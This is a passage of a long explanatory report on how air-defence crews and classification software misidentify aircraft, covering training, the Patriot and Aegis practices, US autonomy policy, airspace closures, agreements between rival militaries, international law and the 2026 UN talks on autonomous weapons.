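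More information takes longer to read, though. In the experiment with confidence scores described earlier, people slowed down and reported a heavier workload but did not perform better overall. In the fact-checking study, a simpler signal with three levels, like a traffic light, helped people about as much as exact probabilities did when they had to decide every case themselves. Such a signal would suit a crew with ten seconds to decide. It would not have corrected the altitude error on *Vincennes*, because it shows the software's confidence in its classification, not what the aircraft is doing.

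#### Training with wrong labels

Crews can practise with staged tracks that include rare objects, broken IFF sets and wrong labels. Patriot crews' rote drills before 2003 did little to prepare them for software that misclassified aircraft. A crew that had practised with a friendly jet displayed as a missile while descending towards its base might have considered that explanation in the minute it had to decide.

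Trainers have to include wrong labels more often in exercises than they occur in service. If one label in 500 is wrong in service, a crew that sees 100 labels in an exercise with the same error rate has an 82 per cent chance of meeting no errors. But if a third of the practice labels are wrong, the crew may learn to reject correct ones and let real attackers through. One remedy is to vary the error rate between exercises and tell crews afterwards what it was.

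Showing operators a few errors may not be enough either. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people who saw three wrong figures at the start treated later figures in almost the same way as the other participants. Explaining why the software fails on particular tracks may therefore matter more than showing that it can fail.

Training also goes out of date when the software changes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend qualification standards for users, with requalification where the technology makes it necessary. As an example of what can happen without such standards, they cite Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023. Tesla sent the cars a software update intended to keep drivers attentive, but drivers received only a text summary that they could skip. An air-defence unit could require its crew to pass a new test before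 using a new classifier version, though this would delay improvements, including fixes for known errors.

### A first response that can be reversed

A crew can begin with a reversible response, such as a radio warning, pointing a camera at the object or sending a fighter to look. This reduces the harm from a false alarm without requiring a better label. It works best against slow objects. A fighter already in the air 60 kilometres away needs 200 seconds to reach the object at 300 metres a second, which is longer than the 160 seconds available in the main example. A drone that a distant radar detects 60 kilometres out takes 20 minutes to arrive at 50 metres a second, which leaves time for a fighter to reach it and report back.

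Visual checks have a mixed record. NATO pilots over the Baltic states have used them to establish that an object was a drone before deciding whether to fire. Over Iraq in 1994, F-15 pilots visually misidentified two Black Hawks as Iraqi helicopters. The Soviet pilot who intercepted Korean Air Lines 007 over Sakhalin saw its lights but, by his own later account, did not mention its windows. A useful procedure would therefore have the pilot describe specific features, such as windows, markings and engines, to someone who has not already decided what the aircraft is. In the Korean Air Lines case, this would have given the generals the information one of them was asking for.

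Sending a friendly aircraft to check a suspected target can also create new dangers. A missile crew may confuse the two, and the check may use up the best moment to shoot. Some steps short of firing can also look threatening to the other pilot. When a Patriot radar illuminated a US F-16 in 2003, the pilot fired a missile in response. A crew can easily turn a fire-control radar back off, but the pilot it illuminates may respond before they do.

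### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have run similar air-defence software with quite different operating practices. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared the two services in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Function | Navy's Aegis | Army's Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Software assigns an identity | Separate settings for IFF queries, identification and removing clutter | Automatic identification mode |
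| Software picks out threats, a person fires | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic engagement mode |

The services differed mainly in how they expected crews to use these functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave very little time. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that the IFF equipment might well be faulty.

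Changing the mode would not have been enough to undo the Army's habits. The CSET study reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track. This probably refers to the Tornado, since Hawley reports that the batteries in the F/A-18 incident were in automatic mode. If so, the system needed the Tornado crew's approval to fire, and the crew gave it on the basis of the wrong label.

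The Navy sensibly told sailors to distrust IFF, but in the same manual it instructed them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. That rule made a broken transponder a reason to fire. Kahn and colleagues themselves stress that *Vincennes* shot down an airliner despite the Navy's preference for human decisions. The month after they published, *Gettysburg* fired on two friendly jets.

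This comparison is good evidence that an organisation's choices can make weapons with the same kind of software behave very differently, but it gives little basis for judging which organisation was safer. Patriot crews in 2003 and the crew of *Vincennes* faced different threats and air traffic, and nobody has published how many tracks each service identified correctly. The services also made several choices at once, so the effect of the default mode can't be separated from that of crew size or training.

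### The US directive in December 2026

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) sets US policy on these choices. It took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It calls for broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A commander who considered the threat and the air traffic before switching on automatic fire for one night could therefore comply even if nobody reviewed a single target.

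Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition covers a veto system, which fires unless the operator stops it, but not a system that waits for approval. Just Security, a law and policy site, warned in July 2026 that people routinely confuse the terms for these categories.

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts several kinds of system from this review, including supervised weapons that defend occupied bases and crewed ships against sudden or saturation attacks. Much of air defence falls under that exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that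 no weapon had yet been required to undergo it.

The 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, but news coverage up to early December gives no sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. The memorandum also keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

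A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego added that adversaries might trick hastily fielded systems into causing such incidents so that host countries would restrict US bases and flights. This is speculative, but the drone controllers that fooled a radio detector show that such a deception might cost little.

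The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the "human judgment" requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not say what that judgement would involve. Allied wording is no more specific. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A crew with 90 seconds and a good display could meet any of these requirements, and arguably so could a crew with five seconds and a single symbol.

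Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports on a Pentagon memo of 28 September that tells officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks. The memo covers safety reviews, radio frequencies and permission to connect software, but not the decision to fire. Slow approval can endanger troops such as the soldiers at Port Shuaiba. But during a safety review, someone could notice that a weapon's criteria for identifying missiles also fit a friendly jet.

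### Should software decide alone?

Iran Air 655 is the best argument in the accident record for delegating the decision to fire to software. Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but frightened crew members misread it. Software that fired only at descending aircraft would not have shot it down. That software would also have failed to fire at a real attacker that stayed level, so the example somewhat overstates the benefit of delegation.

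Supporters of delegation also point to the scale of modern attacks. The CSIS paper counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of nearly 180 objects a day. It argues that people cannot process the volume of data or keep up with the pace of decisions. The figures support the point about volume better than the point about pace, because 96 per cent of the objects were propeller-driven drones, each of which leaves a crew more than two minutes in the time budget. More operators and consoles could handle some of the volume, though Ukraine, for one, has few people to spare, and no number of operators would be enough for the fast missiles.

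Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, in their fact-checking task. The best arrangement would still send some cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Fact-checkers can measure this because their test statements have known answers. An air-defence unit rarely learns what a track was and has no comparable set of real attackers, so it cannot establish in the same way that people have become unnecessary.

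Requiring a person to approve each shot helps only if that person can tell a correct label from a wrong one. Suppose the software labels 100 tracks as hostile during a raid and 10 of the labels are wrong. An operator who can see each aircraft's height, route and IFF history might reject 7 of the wrong labels and 5 of the 90 correct ones. The unit would then make 3 mistaken shots instead of 10 and let 5 attackers through. An operator who sees only the hostile symbol and rejects one label in ten at random would, on average, prevent 1 mistaken shot and let 9 attackers through. The unit would do better without that operator unless a mistaken shot is more than nine times as bad as letting an attacker through.

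Supporters of delegation can conclude from this result that nominal approval wastes time and should be removed, while opponents can conclude that the operator needs better evidence. The choice depends partly on whether such evidence exists and whether there is time to read it. When a missile arrives too fast for anyone to review the evidence, human judgement is limited to setting the system's bounds in advance. Those bounds can be much wider in an empty stretch of closed airspace than on the approach to an airbase, where the Tornado met the criteria for a missile.

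Delegation also changes how errors spread. If 60 batteries run the same software and it mistakes a certain descending jet for a missile, all 60 will tend to make that mistake until someone changes the criteria. Sixty crews would vary more, although crews trained in the same drills can also share an error. A person at the console can stop after the first wrong shot, if someone recognises it as wrong. On *Gettysburg*, the order to cease fire came almost five minutes after the first radio warning.

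## Controls between agencies and between states

A crew can judge only the aircraft its radar detects, using whatever information others have given it. Aviation authorities, allied headquarters and governments can keep airliners out of the area or tell the crew which aircraft to expect. If the crew still makes a mistake, these bodies can explain it to the other side before anyone retaliates.

### Fewer unknown aircraft

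Suppose a long-range radar that filters out birds tracks 1,000 aircraft in a month, 10 of them hostile. Its classifier has the same 98 per cent detection rate and 2 per cent false-alarm rate as in the earlier example. It flags nearly all of the 10 hostile aircraft and about 20 of the 990 harmless ones, so about a third of its threat labels are correct. If flight plans and transponder data are used to rule out nine in ten harmless aircraft before classification, only 99 harmless aircraft remain. False alerts fall to about 2, and the share of correct threat labels rises to 83 per cent.

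A drone-detection radar gains much less, because it also tracks birds and cars, which have no flight plans. If 900 of the 9,990 harmless tracks in the earlier example were known aircraft, removing them would raise precision only from 4.7 to 5.1 per cent. It would still be worth doing, because those aircraft carry passengers.

Both calculations assume that no attacker passes as a known aircraft. The classifier would not assess an attacker who copied an airliner's code and route, just as it does not assess the real airliners, so the attacker would count as a miss.

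#### Closing the airspace

The most direct measure is to route airliners elsewhere. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs civil aviation, allows states to close their airspace for military need or public safety. Governments at war often hesitate to do this because a closure costs them overflight fees and may reveal that they expect an attack.

Partial airspace closures depend on guessing correctly what weapons are below. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Three days earlier Ukraine had closed the airspace up to 32,000 feet, and the airliner was flying at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board counted 160 airliners over the area that day and concluded that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely. Full closures would almost certainly have saved both this flight and Ukraine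 International 752, whatever the missile crews believed about their targets.

Closing airspace, however, makes it more dangerous for anyone who strays in. If a closure removes all but one of the 990 harmless aircraft, 10 of the remaining 11 are hostile. The crew would be 91 per cent sure that a track was an attacker before looking at it, which is about the threshold for firing when firing on a harmless aircraft is ten times as bad as letting an attacker through. Soviet generals reasoned in roughly this way about Korean Air Lines 007. A closure therefore still needs someone who can reach a lost pilot by radio and tell the battery that the aircraft is lost.

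Authorities can also close airspace to protect aircraft from their own side's weapons. *Confusion Reigned in Hours-Long Shutdown of Air Space Over El Paso* (2026), from ASIS International, attributes the Texas closure to poor communication between the border agency, the FAA and the Pentagon. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to meet on 20 February to discuss whether the anti-drone laser endangered aircraft, but the border agency used the laser before then. The ten-day closure would have ended the day after the meeting, though no official has confirmed that the two dates are connected.

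#### Sharing flight data

Air-defence units need to know about any airliners still flying in their area. Most airliners broadcast their identity, height and position every second or so, and air traffic controllers hold their flight plans. In 1988 the US warships in the Gulf had no arrangement for coordinating with civil controllers, according to ICAO's inquiry into Iran Air 655. The crew of *Vincennes* had a printed timetable, which could not show delays.

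States have even shared such data with adversaries. Two years after the loss of the Korean airliner, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their control centres in Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk, so that controllers could ask each other about a civil aircraft that appeared where it should not. In 2011 NATO and Russia began exchanging air traffic data along their borders, mainly to spot hijacked airliners. NATO suspended its practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The suspension was politically understandable, but it ended the exchange just as misidentification became more likely.

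Broadcast positions also depend on satellite navigation, which armies jam where they deploy air defences. A correct identification helps only if it reaches the people with weapons, which remains uncertain at Borris.

#### Remote identification and allied IFF

Drones have a weaker equivalent. The United States and the European Union require many of them to broadcast an identity, their position, and the location of the pilot or take-off point, usually over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Suppose 100 hobby drones and one hostile drone pass a base in a year, and the hostile one stays silent. If 90 of the hobby drones broadcast, a silent drone has a 1 in 11 chance of being the hostile one. If only half do, the chance is 1 in 51. Either chance might be high enough to justify sending a patrol to look for the pilot, but both are far too low to justify firing over a crowd. The broadcasts are also unencrypted,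 so an attacker can imitate a compliant hobbyist.

Allies reduce unknown military tracks by agreeing on IFF codes, the times when the codes change, and return corridors with set heights and speeds. A pilot whose transponder has failed can still show that the jet is friendly by where and how it flies. These procedures exist throughout NATO, but a unit can fail to follow them, as the Patriot battery with the missing Mode 1 codes did in 2003. No military has published a comparison of mistaken shots with and without such procedures, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic and on investigations of incidents where they were absent.

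### Agreements between adversaries

Rival militaries share few codes, but they have agreed on ways to warn and question each other.

| Agreement | Parties | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union | Keep a direct link working for emergencies |
| Accident measures, 1971 | United States, Soviet Union | Report unidentified objects on missile-warning systems at once, if they could create a risk of nuclear war |
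| Incidents at sea, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | No simulated attacks on ships; caution near the other side's ships and aircraft; notice of dangerous activities |
| Launch notification, 1988 | United States, Soviet Union | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches |
| Airspace violations, 1991 | India, Pakistan | Keep combat aircraft 10 km from the border; investigate violations promptly and tell the other side |
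| Vienna Document, 2011 version | Most states in Europe, the United States, Canada and Central Asia | At least 42 days' notice of large exercises |

#### Hotlines

A hotline agreement obliges governments to maintain the equipment but not to answer messages. The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked as intended in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the US intelligence ship *Liberty*, by Israel's account in error. President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that the carrier aircraft taking off in the Mediterranean were going to investigate. His message clarified the purpose of the flights, which no radar could have determined.

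In February 2023 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after a fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, but Beijing declined. Governments may show displeasure by refusing a call, so a hotline is least dependable just after a shootdown.

A warning can also arrive too late. On 17 September 2018 a Syrian missile crew firing at Israeli jets hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane instead, killing all 15 people on board. Russia said Israel had warned it over their hotline less than a minute before the air strike. Israel disputed Russia's account and blamed the Syrian crew. If Russia was right about the timing, its officers had almost no chance to move the plane, let alone warn a Syrian battery. Russia responded by giving Syria more advanced S-300 missiles.

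#### Rules for encounters

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea has the best evidence of success. According to US Navy figures, serious incidents with Soviet forces fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty in 1982–83. This is only a before-and-after comparison by one of the parties, and relations between the two countries had changed in other ways. But those relations were poor in 1983, so a friendlier mood is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

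Written rules don't guarantee the same result elsewhere. The United States and China adopted non-binding rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Chinese government may have wanted the intercepts to feel dangerous, and rules meant to prevent accidents do little to stop deliberate risk-taking.

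#### Notice of launches and exercises

Advance notice, like a flight plan, gives operators an innocent explanation for a strange track before it appears. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a US submarine-launched missile. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights, and Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike, though experts disagree about how close this came to disaster.

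An attacker can also use an exercise as cover. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks. Crews who treat an announced exercise as proof of harmless intent would therefore be less alert solely because of what the other side told them.

#### Admitting a mistake

India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022, killing nobody. A 2005 agreement required the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests, but it did not cover cruise missiles or accidents. India admitted the error two days after the launch, once Pakistan had made the incident public, and later dismissed three officers. Pakistan had already held back by then, so the admission can't explain its initial restraint, though it may have made that restraint easier to sustain.

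A deliberate attacker can also claim a mistake. Suppose 90 per cent of governments that fire by mistake admit it within a day, and 30 per cent of those that fire on purpose make the same claim. The claim then multiplies the odds that the firing was a mistake by only 3. If it comes with radar recordings that only 3 per cent of deliberate attackers could fake, the factor rises to 30. Prompt access to evidence may therefore matter more than an apology.

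Denials have the same weakness. Rostampour reports that Russia's embassy in Brussels denied having any interest in or motive for the drone flights reported over Belgium in 2025. Russia would probably have said this whether or not it was responsible.

### What the law requires of an uncertain label

Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which states adopted in 1984 after the loss of the Korean airliner, took effect in 1998. It requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and not to endanger the people on board if they intercept one. A state may order an intruding airliner to land, and the pilot must obey, but the aircraft remains protected even if the pilot disobeys. The article preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, so it does not settle what a government may do about a hijacked airliner heading for a city.

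The article contains no exception for a crew that mistook an airliner for a bomber, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaches it. In May 2025 ICAO's governing council found Russia responsible under the article for the loss of Flight 17, its first decision on the merits of such a dispute between states. Russia rejects responsibility and appealed to the International Court of Justice. The ruling shows that the article can lead to a finding of responsibility, but because it came almost eleven years after the shootdown, it doesn't show that the article restrains crews.

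In armed conflict, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Its definition of an attack includes acts of defence, so the duty applies to a battery protecting a base. The United States, Iran and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but many lawyers consider the duty binding on every state under customary international law.

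The protocol sets no percentage threshold. What is "feasible" depends on the time and equipment available, so a crew with 90 seconds may have to send another IFF query that a crew with five seconds could skip. On *Vincennes*, reading the aircraft's altitude from a console was plainly feasible because it took only a moment. A classifier could raise the standard, because a crew that can see a low confidence score has a reason to look again. The availability of cheap transponder receivers could arguably raise it too, if a government knew that its air-defense batteries lacked them.

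The protocol also requires that, in case of doubt, people be presumed civilians and objects normally used by civilians be presumed not to serve a military purpose. The presumption about objects would cover an airliner suspected of carrying troops, but it fits a radar track less well, because the crew doubts whether the track is an airliner. Even so, a crew that fired at a track it thought had a 10 per cent chance of being hostile would have trouble defending the shot, although the cost rule would permit it if failing to fire at a hostile aircraft were ten times as bad as firing at one that was not hostile. The law therefore limits how heavily a military may weight its own losses, but it does not set a figure.

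### The UN talks in December 2026

Neither treaty mentions software that selects targets. Governments have discussed such software for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, their group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. A review conference in November had to decide what to do with those elements.

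Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the last night of the conference, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

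The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but that deadline will pass without one.

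#### Do the texts cover air defence?

The September definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A missile battery in automatic mode that could hit a crewed aircraft would therefore seem to qualify, even if its task is to stop missiles.

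States can still argue about what the text allows. Türkiye said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person had already authorised. A navy could make the same argument for a ship's automatic defences.

The definition may also cover more than the battery. It includes weapons and technological components "operating together", and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this could include parts of a sensor network that might supply data to a weapon. On that reading, an airport radar that supplies a battery with civil tracks could need a legal review as part of a weapon. That requirement might discourage the data sharing that protects airliners.

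*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, expresses less concern about older defensive systems. It argues that these systems look for simple targets, such as projectiles in the sky, so their operators are more likely to understand what will trigger them. The loss of the Tornado, which resulted from Patriot's hand-written criteria, is a strong counterexample.

#### Do they limit errors?

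The provision in the drafts that came closest to limiting errors required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep this July provision. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that US and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable and reliable" deleted in the last 15 hours of the September talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the same report, adds that they also removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. These accounts rest partly on anonymous sources, but the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria telling a later meeting that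 a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The deleted wording would not have set a maximum error rate either. "Adequately" could mean one mistaken engagement in a hundred or one in a million. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for states to test weapons in realistic simulations, reduce automation bias, provide understandable displays and ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time. Those measures address many of the failures in the accident record, but the draft contained no numbers and no pass-or-fail test for weapons. It also left open whether to exclude certain types of system later.

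The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships. This would stop a military from programming a battery to attack civilian aircraft suspected of carrying troops, but a battery programmed to attack only missiles could still hit a mislabelled airliner.

Political declarations are no more exact. More than fifty states have endorsed a US-led declaration from 2023, which calls for rigorous testing, training against automation bias and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a further set of principles on military AI, but the United States and China did not. Neither declaration is binding, sets a limit on mistaken engagements or requires militaries to publish how many they make.
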